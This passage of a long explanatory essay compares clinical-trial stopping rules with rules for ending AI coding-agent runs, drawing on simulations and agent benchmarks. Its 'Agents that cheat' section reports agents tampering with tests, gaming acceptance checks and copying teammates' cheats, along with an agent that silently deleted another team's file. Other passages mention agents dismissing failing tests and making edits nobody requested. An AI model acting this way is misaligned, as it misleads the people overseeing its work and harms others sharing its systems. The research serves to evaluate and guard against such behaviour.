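Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials with up to 200 patients per arm, in which the treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, and another 50,000 in which it did nothing. They allowed a false-positive rate of 2.5%. With 20 looks, power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was 86% for an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary and 72% for the e-process. With five looks the gap was wider, at 87% to 69%. The e-process's false-positive rate was 1.2% at 20 looks, so it was stricter than it needed to be. An ordinary test at every look had a false-positive rate of 15%.

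Power depends heavily on the size of the stake. In this trial, staking 31% of the money gave 72% power, but staking 10% gave only 12%, because the money grew too slowly to reach $40 in time. The e-process also has trouble detecting small effects. When Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a treatment that cut deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%, the e-process detected the effect in only 31% of trials, even with 2,000 patients per arm.

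They also report that the ranking reverses under continuous monitoring. With a look after every pair of patients, the e-process had 75% power and the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary had only 10%. This is hard to accept, because the boundary's false-positive rate in that simulation was 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%, and a boundary that is too lenient should gain power. Lan and DeMets derived α₁ from this kind of boundary under continuous observation, and their formula gives a final critical value of 2.24, not much above the 2.04 for five looks. Under the usual normal approximation, that boundary would have about 86% power in the simulated trial. The approximation breaks down for the first few patients, which may explain the discrepancy.

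The better reason to use an e-process is that it needs no planned end. An error-spending boundary depends on the information fraction, which is a share of some total, so it requires at least an estimate of that total. An e-process also doesn't depend on a normal approximation, so its guarantee holds even after a few observations.

### An ordinary interval under continuous monitoring

People who compare AI agents are also tempted to stop when they like the result. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured the consequences with poker-playing language models. They adjusted the results of 71,439 hands so that the average advantage was exactly zero, then used them to create 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries of up to 5,000 hands each. After every hand from the 30th onwards, they calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the player's advantage and stopped as soon as it excluded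 zero.

They claimed an advantage or disadvantage in 1,227 of the 2,000 entries (61%), although none existed. Half of those claims came within 59 hands.

Li and colleagues then rechecked each claim with confidence sequences, which are intervals built to have a 95% probability of containing the true value at every look simultaneously. One type rejected all 1,227 false claims and another rejected all but one. The second type is more practical, but its guarantee is only approximate. When the researchers used it alone to monitor the entries for all 5,000 hands, it produced false claims in 10.4% of entries, about twice the intended rate. When they added a real advantage of a tenth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, it detected the advantage in 81% of entries.

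A team comparing two coding agents could make the same mistake by running benchmark tasks one at a time and announcing a winner as soon as the gap looks significant. The team could use the same remedies, with tasks in place of hands or patients. Li and colleagues assumed a fixed agent and independent hands, and a benchmark can come reasonably close to meeting both assumptions.

### Where a single run differs from a trial

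Deciding whether to stop one run is a harder problem, because a run lacks most of what makes the trial methods work.

Group-sequential boundaries rely on each group of patients in a trial adding new information, which is possible because patients' outcomes are independent of one another. The boundaries fail for an agent's run because each step depends on the ones before it. If an agent misunderstands a bug at step 5 and writes its own tests at step 8, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and forty passing tests may provide little more evidence than one.

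E-processes are more forgiving because Ville's inequality allows observations to depend on the past, provided that each factor averages at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. This condition is hard to verify in a coding run. In a clinical trial, randomisation guarantees it when the treatment has no effect, whatever the patients' response rate, but a coding run has no equivalent safeguard. The 5% in the example was an assumption, and the real chance that a wrong patch passes a self-test depends on the task, the test and the agent.

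A trial studies the same treatment throughout, but an agent keeps editing its patch, so earlier passes refer to code that no longer exists. If the agent carried the running total from one version to the next, a total of 20 would be evidence that at least one version was correct, but not necessarily the last. Restarting the total at 1 after every edit fixes that but gives each wrong version its own 5% chance of being accepted. For up to twenty versions, a team could divide the 5% equally among them, which raises the threshold from 20 to 400 and means a patch would need three straight passes instead of two. This limits the total risk even if the versions are closely related, but only if the 5% pass rate is right for every wrong version, whatever came before it.

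Runs rarely have a meaningful information fraction either. Step count is as poor a measure of progress here as it is in a step cap, so error spending that measures information in steps would give a precise answer based on a meaningless number.

The most serious difference is that an agent can react to the check, while a patient's heart can't respond to the critical value in the protocol. A coding agent reads the test output and edits the code until the output changes. It should do this, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the patch is right. If a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing on each of twenty tries, the chance that one gets through is 64%. If the chance per try rises to 10% for the last ten because the agent is learning how to satisfy the check, the total rises to 79%. An agent that rewrites the test or adds a special case for it can pass every time. The finding that boards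 gain little by choosing when to look can't be relied on here, because it assumes that they can't alter the patients' results.

Even a perfect calculation would address only the check's random errors. If a self-test covers the wrong behaviour, every rerun will pass, and no boundary can correct for that.

### Past runs as the population

Some guarantees hold again if a team treats each complete run as one observation, for example when it replays a stopping rule on recorded runs and counts the mistakes. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the team scores each run only once, after all the looks.

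*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the reasoning a model writes before it answers a question. Its rule stops the model when a measure of the model's confidence rises above an upper threshold, which suggests that the answer is ready, or falls below a lower threshold, which suggests that the problem is too hard. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model needs increasing confidence to continue.

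The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. For the upper threshold, the error is stopping with a wrong answer. For the lower one, it is giving up on a problem that the model would have solved, weighted by how much of the remaining reasoning would have given the right answer. Wang and colleagues try many thresholds on a set of problems with known answers, add a safety margin for the size of the set, and keep the most efficient threshold whose adjusted error is still below ε. The guarantee has the form

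P(error rate on new problems ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance that the set of known problems was misleading.

One test used 50 competition maths problems to set the thresholds and about 960 others to check them, repeated over 40 random splits. The error rate consistently stayed below the target with the safety margin, but many splits exceeded the target without it. The lower threshold was most useful on hard problems. When the model could not solve three quarters of the problems, a rule with only an upper threshold often used its whole budget, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

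Wang and colleagues tested only maths and science questions, and they acknowledge that current confidence measures do not work well on less structured tasks. Coding runs would need a different signal, but the method for choosing a threshold could stay the same. If a team wants to be 95% sure that its rule stops no more than 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, it can replay the rule on 100 successful past runs and accept it if it stops at most four. Five would be too many, because a rule with a true rate of 10% would stop five or fewer almost 6% of the time. With fewer than 29 successful runs, the team could not be 95% sure even if the rule stopped none of them. These figures apply only to a single rule chosen in advance, because a team that tries twenty rules on the same runs and keeps the best may be choosing one that did well by luck.

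An e-process can also use past runs instead of the rate at which wrong patches pass a test. The team asks how much more common the observed history is among runs that succeeded than among runs that failed. If the team knew this ratio exactly, Ville's inequality would apply at every step of a new run drawn from the same population. In practice, the team has to estimate the ratio. E-valuator, a method for predicting that a run will fail, takes this approach.

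In either case, the team's guarantee holds on average across runs, not for each individual run. If nine runs in ten are short, a rule with a 5% false-stop rate could wrongly stop 2% of short runs and 32% of long ones. Calibrating the rule separately for long runs would help, but most teams have fewer long runs to calibrate on. Several attempts at the same task also provide less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

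The promise also depends on new runs resembling the old ones. A new model, a different scaffold or harder tasks can break it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the safety margin kept errors below the target when they set thresholds on maths problems and tested them on science questions, or the reverse. Going from problems with short reasoning to problems with long reasoning caused more trouble, especially for the lower threshold. Teams that calibrate on quick bug fixes and then leave agents alone overnight would be making a similar jump. An agent that learns about the rule, through its instructions or training, may also behave differently from the agents in the recorded runs.

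Teams can test for this by letting a random sample of stopped runs continue anyway. Each continued run shows whether the stop was a mistake, and these results are close to independent, unlike the steps of a single run. If at most 10% of stops should be mistakes, the team can start an e-process at 1, multiply it by 3 for each mistake and by 7/9 (about 0.78) for each correct stop, and withdraw the rule when the value reaches 20. Mistakes in all of the first three stops would be enough, as would five in the first 14. Even if the team checks the value after every result, the chance of ever withdrawing a rule that meets the 10% target is at most 5%.

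## Stopping because the work is done

Most coding runs end when the agent decides that it has finished. "Finished" can mean that the patch is correct, that the self-tests pass, that the agent says it is done or that the user is satisfied. These usually go together, but any two of them can come apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an export function that leaves out the last row of a spreadsheet:

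| What is true | What isn't | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is correct | The self-tests pass | One test needs an internet connection, which the agent's sandbox blocks |
| The patch is correct | The agent says it is done | The agent is still rechecking the fix 40 steps later |
| The patch is correct | The user is satisfied | The agent also renamed 20 functions that the user wanted left alone |
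| The agent says it is done | The self-tests pass | The agent dismissed a failing test as unrelated |
| The user is satisfied | The self-tests pass | The failing test covers a feature that the user is about to delete |
| The agent says it is done | The user is satisfied | The agent decided that the missing row was intentional and changed nothing |

Self-tests can also pass when the code is wrong. If they use only small files, they may pass while the function still drops the last row of large ones.

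Yang and colleagues encountered the case in the first row while preparing their experiments. In their sandbox, which had no network, even the developers' own fixes failed the hidden tests on 28 of 106 tasks, mostly because the tests needed a connection. The case in the third row seems to be common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which 43% involve overeagerness and 1% involve tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model categorized them, so the figures are only a rough guide to what annoys people.

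Of the four, only the self-tests and the agent's own statement are available to a stopping rule during the run.

### How much work follows a correct patch

Cim and colleagues measured how long agents keep working after they have solved the problem. A logging program between the scaffold and the model saved the difference between the current code and the original before forwarding each request. After the run, they graded every distinct patch with the benchmark's official tests in a separate container, so the grading couldn't influence the agent.

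If the first correct patch appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, the share of the run that comes after the solution is (S − F)/S. The core experiments used two open models on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages. These are the medians for successful runs:

| Model and benchmark | Step of first correct patch | Last step | Share of steps after the first correct patch |
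|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 48 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 95 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 54% |

Two commercial models worked faster but also kept working after they had a correct patch. On Verified, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had one by step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps. GPT-6 Luna continued for another 6.

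After the first correct patch, agents mostly checked their work. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took up 48–63% of the remaining steps, and reading files and searching the code took up another 15–29%. Further source edits were usually only 2–6%, although they reached 19% for a third open model, Seed-OSS, on the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

In 61–96% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the patch stayed correct to the end. In most of the others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, but in 1–8% of all these runs it broke the patch and submitted a wrong one. Laguna on Multilingual was the least stable, breaking and repairing the patch in 31% of runs and submitting a wrong one in 8%.

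These figures make continued work look worse than it is, because Cim and colleagues start counting once the patch is correct, when the hidden-test result can only stay the same or get worse. The same checking also helps agents whose patches are still wrong. In the SWE-bench Pro runs where Seed-OSS eventually reached a correct patch, its first edit was correct only 38% of the time, and it needed 3.6 different patches on average. Stopping after the first edit would have lost the other 62% of those successes. A fair test of a stopping rule has to count both the correct patches it protects from later damage and the wrong ones it leaves unfixed.

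### Two rules based on self-tests

Yang and colleagues ran such a test by replaying recorded runs. They reran each run's commands without calling the model, saved the patch after every command and graded the distinct patches with hidden tests. For newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked. The final patch matched the original in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. Because replay compares two endings of the same run, it was as precise as comparing separate runs on 4 to 60 times as many tasks.

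The researchers used two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent is the simpler one, while SWE-agent has its own file viewer and editor and prompts the agent to review its work before submitting. For Qwen3.6-27B, the model they studied most closely, a self-test passed in 60% of mini-SWE-agent runs. The model then ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had when the test passed. With SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 90% of runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs came afterwards.

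Under the first-pass rule, the agent submits the patch as soon as a self-test passes. Under the twice-passed rule, it waits until self-tests have passed twice with no change to the patch in between. A second pass is useful even when rerunning the test adds no evidence about the code, because it shows that the agent continued after the first pass without finding a reason to edit.

The table gives the saving in cost and the change in the percentage of runs that succeeded, both compared with letting the agent finish.

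| Model and scaffold | First pass | Twice passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 24–31% saved, up to 3.9 points lost | 23% saved, 1.0 point lost |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 60% saved, 5.4 points lost | 54% saved, 2.8 points lost |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 19% saved, 1.7 points gained | 14% saved, 0.9 points gained |

Several other models hardly ever triggered either rule. Qwen3-Coder used a recognisable test command only 34 times in 230 runs, because it checked its fixes with its own scripts. Counting scripts as tests helped one of the Gemma models, many of whose runs otherwise ended at a limit, but it lowered Qwen3.6's score by between 5.7 and 8.7 points, so it isn't a general solution.

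A perfect stopping rule, applied in hindsight and allowed to stop only when a self-test passes, would have cut Qwen3.6's costs by 25% in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent without losing any successes. The twice-passed rule saves nearly as much, so a better rule of the same kind could mainly improve quality. A perfect rule that could stop at any point would have cut costs by about 75% in mini-SWE-agent, but nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed.

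Step caps did much worse. A cap at the 75th percentile of run length saved 13–21% and lost 8–16 points when it simply ended the run. When the capped agent could submit its current patch, it still lost up to 4.3 points.

### The test of whether quality was preserved

Before the last set of mini-SWE-agent runs, Yang and colleagues wrote down two requirements for the twice-passed rule. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change in cost had to show a saving of at least 10%, and the whole interval for the change in success rate had to stay above −2 points. Trial statisticians call the second requirement a non-inferiority test, and use it to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment isn't much less effective than the usual one.

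On 386 new runs, the rule saved 22.8% of the cost, which easily met the first requirement. Success fell by only 1.0 point, but the confidence interval included losses of more than 2 points. The test therefore established neither that the rule preserved quality nor that it did harm.

The same test had originally succeeded, but the first scoring method missed changes that the agent had staged (marked for its next commit), so some finished patches looked empty. After the researchers corrected this error, more of the final patches counted as successes, and the measured loss from stopping early rose from 0.0 to 1.0 point. They also kept their plans in dated internal records, which protect less against later changes to the test than a publicly registered trial protocol does.

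### When stopping early loses successes

Yang and colleagues break the effect of a stopping rule into three parts. For any run, let Q(stop) be 1 if the patch at the stop passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q(end) be the same for the patch the agent would have submitted had it not been stopped. Stopping changes the result by Q(stop) − Q(end).

If the rule never fires, the two patches are the same and the difference is zero. It is also zero if the rule fires but the agent would have left the patch alone afterwards. Only runs in which the rule fires and the patch would later have changed can affect the average. Let

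- r be the share of runs in which the rule fires
- u be the share of those runs in which the patch would have changed after the stop
- δ be the average of Q(end) − Q(stop) in the runs where both happen.

The average change in success over all runs is then

ΔQ = −r × u × δ

δ is the number of repairs minus the number of breakages, divided by the number of runs whose patch changed. If later changes repair more patches than they break, δ is positive and stopping early reduces the number of successful runs.

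In SWE-agent, the first-pass rule fired in about 347 of 386 runs. In roughly 150 of those, the agent went on to change the patch. Its changes turned 24 failing patches into passing ones and 3 passing patches into failing ones, a net gain of 21. That makes r = 0.90, u = 0.43 and δ = 21/150 = 0.14, so

ΔQ = −0.90 × 0.43 × 0.14 ≈ −0.054

The rule lost 21 successes in 386 runs, which is the 5.4 points in the table.

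The same calculation explains why the twice-passed rule did more damage in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent. Later edits were about equally useful in the two scaffolds, but the agent made them four times as often in SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, r was 0.88, u was 0.40 and δ was 0.08. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule would stop 880, the agent would have changed the patch in 352 of them, and those changes would have produced 28 more successes. In mini-SWE-agent, u was 0.10 and δ was 0.07, and the rule would stop about 430 runs in 1,000 and lose 3 successes. This loss of 0.3 points is an average that includes the runs the researchers used to design the rule, so it is lower than the 1.0-point loss in the replication.

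Under the twice-passed rule, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired (δ = −0.18), so stopping it early raised its success rate.

A team can find r and u from its own recorded runs without hidden tests. Since δ can't be more than 1, the loss can't exceed r × u, which is about 4 points in mini-SWE-agent and 35 points in SWE-agent. A team might accept a limit of 4 points without further work, but 35 is too high to be reassuring. Yang and colleagues tried to estimate the loss more precisely by using the average δ from other models. Their predictions for the twice-passed rule were off by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.50 for a simpler method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The approach also failed for DeepSeek, whose δ has the opposite sign. To learn δ for a new agent, a team has to grade some of the patches that changed.

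### Telling, asking and training agents to stop

An outside rule might be unnecessary if the agent would stop sooner when told to. The standard mini-SWE-agent prompt ends with an instruction to test edge cases. Yang and colleagues replaced it with one to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Costs fell by 8.4%, but runs became only about one step shorter.

The researchers also asked the agent, at its first passing self-test, whether it would submit now. It said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, and mostly ignored the question and ran another command to check its work. When it chose to keep working, its patch was already correct 61–72% of the time.

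The researchers also gave a fresh copy of the same model the bug report, the patch and the output of the passing test, and asked it whether to submit. Stopping at its first yes saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for the twice-passed rule on the same runs. Both methods lowered quality by 0.5 points under the original scoring. The fresh copy was too cautious, and recommended more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. Claude Code's `/goal` also relies on a separate model, but that model is given the whole conversation.

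Training the model to stop worked much better. Yang and colleagues took Qwen3.6's own runs, cut them where the twice-passed rule would have stopped, and added a submission as the next action. They trained the model on 215 of these examples and on 896 earlier moments when it should carry on as usual. They ran the training six times with different random seeds and tested the results on 256 new tasks. On average, the trained agents cost 30% less and their solve rate was 1.2 percentage points lower. Across seeds, the change in solve rate ranged from a 3.1-point drop to a 1.2-point gain. As with the rule itself, the researchers couldn't rule out an average drop of more than 2 points. In SWE-agent, training reduced cost by 57% and the solve rate by 3.2 points.

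The agents had learned to respond to passing tests, not just to finish sooner. Training on the same runs without the stopping examples saved nothing. When the examples stopped at random earlier points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. When the examples stopped at about the right time but not at a passing test, the agent's solve rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of an agent trained on examples that stopped at a passing test.

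The researchers also trained agents on stopping points chosen using the hidden tests, but this worked less well than the twice-passed rule. In mini-SWE-agent, these agents often submitted with no passing self-test, and their solve rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than that of agents trained on the twice-passed rule. An agent can't see the hidden tests during a run, so it can't learn to stop when they pass.

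### Passing tests on wrong patches

All these comparisons measure success against what the agent would have achieved by continuing, so a rule can do well even if the agent hands over a lot of bad code. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the patch failed the hidden tests in about 30% of the runs where a passing self-test triggered the rule.

Choosing the right tests helps, but it doesn't ensure that a patch is correct. The researchers looked at the first passing self-test in 893 runs. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, and 72% of those patches were correct. When the agent ran other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 60% of the patches were correct. A patch can pass the tests in the right file and still be wrong, because the agent's copy usually lacks the tests that the developer added along with the fix.

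An agent that keeps working after its own test passes usually doesn't fix a wrong patch. Of the mini-SWE-agent runs in which a self-test passed, 25–34% had a wrong patch at that moment, and only 2–6% had a wrong patch that the agent later fixed. Stopping then was therefore often reasonable even when the work wasn't done. A team that stops agents at a passing self-test to save money should take the stop to mean only that further work is unlikely to help, and should check the patch before anyone relies on it.

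### Agents that cheat

An agent can also make the evidence of completion look better than it is, by tampering with a test for example. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rest of the range:

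| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models may mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance.

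These rates don't measure how often an agent will falsely claim to be done, because Gray Swan counts not only tampering with the scorer but also crossing a boundary or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A stopping rule that checked only the available space would have accepted the work, since the agent did free up the space.

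Agents that know the rule for accepting work may also try to satisfy it by cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), groups of agents from six leading models worked on shared tasks. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. This figure doesn't show how many would have cheated without that promise. In a separate experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A team that runs many agents on one codebase should therefore hide rejected shortcuts from the other agents.

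Even a patch that passes every hidden test can be poor evidence of what an agent can do on a new problem. NIST, the US standards agency, describes SWE-bench Verified runs in which agents solved the task using information they weren't meant to have.

### The parallel with stopping a trial for benefit

Trial boards face a related problem when they stop a trial because the treatment seems to work. Results fluctuate, so a trial is more likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance makes the treatment look especially good. The boundary limits how often boards judge an ineffective treatment effective, but it doesn't make the estimated benefit accurate.

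Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs to prevent events such as heart attacks. They gave half of the drugs no effect and most of the others a modest one. Each trial had one interim analysis with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for stopping early, and about 47,000 trials crossed it. In these trials, the drug appeared to reduce the risk by a median of 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Large trials that stopped early overestimated the reduction by only about 2 percentage points, because they had already recorded hundreds of events. The error was nearly always in the size of the benefit, and fewer than 1% of the stopped trials tested a harmful drug.

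Real trials show a similar pattern. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early with trials on the same questions that had not. A later study in the same series, *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, puts the average overestimate of relative benefit at about 30%.

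Berry, Carlin and Connor replied that early stopping "does not lead to substantive bias". Berry part-owns a company that designs trials with flexible stopping rules, and Connor works there, but there is a good statistical reason to be cautious about comparing trials that stopped early with those that continued. If trials with a lucky run of results tend to stop early, the ones that continue will include more than their share of unlucky runs, so the gap between the two groups exaggerates the bias. Liu and Garrison avoid this problem because they know the true effect in every simulated trial. Their results suggest that an estimate from a small trial that stopped early is likely to be too high, but not that trials with interim looks are biased in general, since the high and low estimates may largely balance out across all trials.

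Something similar happens when a scaffold stops a run at its first passing self-test, because the run ends when the visible evidence looks best. Every run that stops this way has a passing test, but only about 70% have a correct patch, so a team that reported the share of runs ending in a pass as its success rate would overstate it. The similarity ends there, because a patch either passes the hidden tests or doesn't, so there is no effect size to overestimate.

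As a remedy, a coding team can check the submitted patch with tests that were not used to decide when to end the run. The final analysis of the Brazilian stroke trial provided a partly independent check of this kind, because it included patients whose results had played no part in the decision to stop.

### What a completion rule should require

Before an agent stops because the work is done, it should first test whether the code does what was requested. At least one test should fail on the original code and pass on the new code, since a test that passes on both may have nothing to do with the problem. The project's other tests should pass too, except any that failed before the agent started.

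The scaffold should run these tests itself, on the exact patch that it will hand over. It should run them in a clean copy of the project, to catch a patch that works only because of a file left over from an earlier attempt. It should restore any test files that the agent had no reason to change, so that the agent can't pass by weakening those tests. It should also test the build that people will use, since bugs like the one in Bun's release builds don't show up in debug builds.

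At least one check should be hidden from the agent, and its result should go to a person. If the scaffold returns each failure to the agent and lets it try again, the check becomes another self-test and has the same problem as an unreliable check that the agent reruns until it passes. The instructions shouldn't include a promise to accept any work that passes the visible tests.

How long to wait after the first pass depends on the agent and on the value of a solved task. If waiting for one more pass raises the average cost per run from C₁ to C₂ and the success rate from Q₁ to Q₂, it is worth doing when a solved task is worth more than

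(C₂ − C₁) / (Q₂ − Q₁)

In SWE-agent, waiting for each extra pass, up to the fourth, raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Each additional success took the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million input tokens. Waiting for four passes still saved about a third of the total cost and lowered the success rate by at most 0.6 points, so it is a better choice than two passes for important work. In mini-SWE-agent, waiting past the first pass was rarely worthwhile, except on a set of 115 tasks where stopping at the first pass lowered the success rate by 3 points. That loss was large enough to justify waiting if a solved task was worth a lot.

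A rule that waits for an agent to run the project's tests will rarely fire if the agent rarely runs them. In that case, the scaffold has to run the tests when the agent tries to stop, for example with a Stop hook.

Tests can't show that the user will be happy with the result, but the scaffold can at least list every file the agent changed, deleted or added, and point out any the user didn't mention. A user who asked for one missing spreadsheet row and sees changes to 40 files will know to ask why before merging.

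## Futility in clinical trials

A completion rule cannot stop an agent whose work never looks finished. Trial boards face the same problem when early results are disappointing and the trial has years left to run. They call a trial futile if it is unlikely to reach its goal, usually a statistically significant benefit, by its planned end.

A finding of futility means that a trial is unlikely to succeed, but it proves little about the treatment. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 units. Halfway through, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 17 units wide. If treated patients are 2.2 units better off by then, the interval runs from about −6.4 to 10.7, so the treatment may do nothing or may be as good as the investigators hoped. To show that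 it has no useful effect, the investigators would need an interval narrow enough to exclude any benefit that matters.

Harm is also a separate question from futility. A trial can be futile even if the treatment hurts nobody, and a trial that is on course to succeed can involve a dangerous drug, such as one that shrinks tumours but damages the heart.

### Conditional power

Conditional power is the chance that a trial will end in success, given the data so far and an assumed true effect. The calculation starts from the test statistic Z at the interim look and the information fraction t, which is 0.5 at the halfway point. Statisticians convert Z to

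B = Z√t

because B simply adds up. The value at the interim look plus whatever the remaining patients contribute equals the final test statistic.

Let θ be the average value that the final statistic would take, over many repetitions of the trial, if the assumed effect were true. The remaining patients then add θ(1 − t) on average, with a variance of 1 − t. The trial succeeds if the total reaches 1.96, so

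CP = Φ( (B + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the trial above, an improvement of 2.2 units at the halfway point corresponds to Z = 0.5. That makes B = 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35, and the second half has to add another 1.61.

If the treatment has the effect the trial was designed to detect with 90% power, θ is 3.24, because a normal variable with that average exceeds 1.96 nine times in ten. The second half then adds 1.62 on average, almost exactly what the trial still needs, and conditional power is about 51%. If the current trend continues instead, θ = B/t = 0.71, the second half adds only 0.35 on average, and conditional power is about 4%.

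Both calculations use the same data, but a board that stops trials below 20% would end this one under the current trend and continue it under the designed effect. The designed effect is optimistic, since the results so far suggest a smaller one, while assuming the current trend means treating a very imprecise estimate as if it were the truth.

The current trend is especially unreliable early in a trial. In *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials*, conditional power based on that trend fluctuated widely during the first fifth of a trial, even when the treatment worked as planned. Under the normal model used here, a 20% threshold applied one-fifth of the way through would stop about 18% of trials of a treatment with the designed effect, compared with 9% at the halfway point.

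Readers of a trial report often can't tell which assumption the investigators made. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two thirds of the studies it covered claimed futility without giving statistical details. Eleven reported conditional power, and only two of those stated the assumption about future patients behind it.

### Predictive power and beta spending

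Predictive power avoids choosing a single effect. It averages conditional power over all possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the interim data better. If the investigators start with no opinion about the effect, the average works out as

PP = Φ( (B/t − 1.96) / √((1 − t)/t) )

In the worked example this is Φ(0.71 − 1.96), or about 11%. It is higher than the 4% under the current trend because the true effect may equally be well above or well below the estimate, and a 4% chance can rise much further than it can fall. Investigators can also start from a prior opinion, for example one based on earlier trials, and update it with the interim data.

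Beta spending instead limits the chance that the futility rule will stop a trial of a treatment that works. A trial with 90% power has a 10% chance, called β, of missing a treatment that works as well as the design assumes. Beta spending divides this 10% among the looks, just as error spending divides the false-positive rate. At each look, the statistician sets a cutoff for Z so that a trial of such a treatment has exactly the allotted probability of first falling below a cutoff at that look.

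If the investigators allot 2.5 of the 10 percentage points to a single look halfway through the trial, the boundary is about Z = 0.37, and the trial needs roughly 3% more patients to keep its 90% power. The example trial, at Z = 0.5, would continue.

With a single interim look, each of these methods amounts to a minimum value of Z. The table gives the boundaries at the halfway point and how often each would stop a trial:

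| Futility rule | Stops if Z is below | Stops a treatment that works as designed | Stops a treatment that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power under 20%, current trend | 0.97 | 9.2% | 83% |
| Predictive power under 20% | 0.79 | 6.7% | 79% |
| Beta spending, 2.5 points at halfway | 0.37 | 2.5% | 64% |
| Conditional power under 20%, designed effect | −0.36 | 0.4% | 36% |

Gallo and Roychoudhury consider the rule in the top row aggressive and would not often recommend it. Roughly half of the effective treatments it stops would have failed at the final analysis anyway, so it lowers an effective treatment's chance of success from 90% to about 85%. The rule in the bottom row hardly ever stops an effective treatment, but it lets nearly two thirds of ineffective ones continue.

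A threshold of "20%" therefore means little until investigators calculate both error rates. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, the FDA, the US drug regulator, likewise considers the choice of scale fairly unimportant if investigators have evaluated how the whole design performs.

### Binding and non-binding boundaries

If a trial crosses a binding futility boundary, the board must stop it. Because this rule ends some trials that would otherwise have produced false positives, the investigators may use a less strict significance threshold in the final test.

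If a trial allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly claiming a benefit and has a binding futility boundary at Z = 0.97 halfway through, the critical value at the end can fall from 1.96 to about 1.86. This lower value keeps the false-positive rate at 2.5% only if trials that fall below the boundary stop. If boards always overruled the boundary, the rate would be about 3.1%. The FDA warns that it will probably treat a trial that continues past a binding boundary as having failed, whatever the final result.

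With a non-binding boundary, the final critical value stays at 1.96. The board can overrule the boundary any number of times without raising the false-positive rate above 2.5%. If the board always follows the boundary, the rate is about 2.1%, so the investigators give up a little power for the freedom to use their judgement.

Regulators generally prefer non-binding rules. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, recommends them because a decision about futility may need to account for safety and for outcomes other than the main one. Gallo and Roychoudhury add other reasons for a board to hesitate, such as a change in the kind of patients enrolling, a better result on secondary outcomes, or signs that one subgroup is benefiting. The board can also let the trial continue to a later interim analysis without committing to run it to its planned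 end.

### The aducanumab trials

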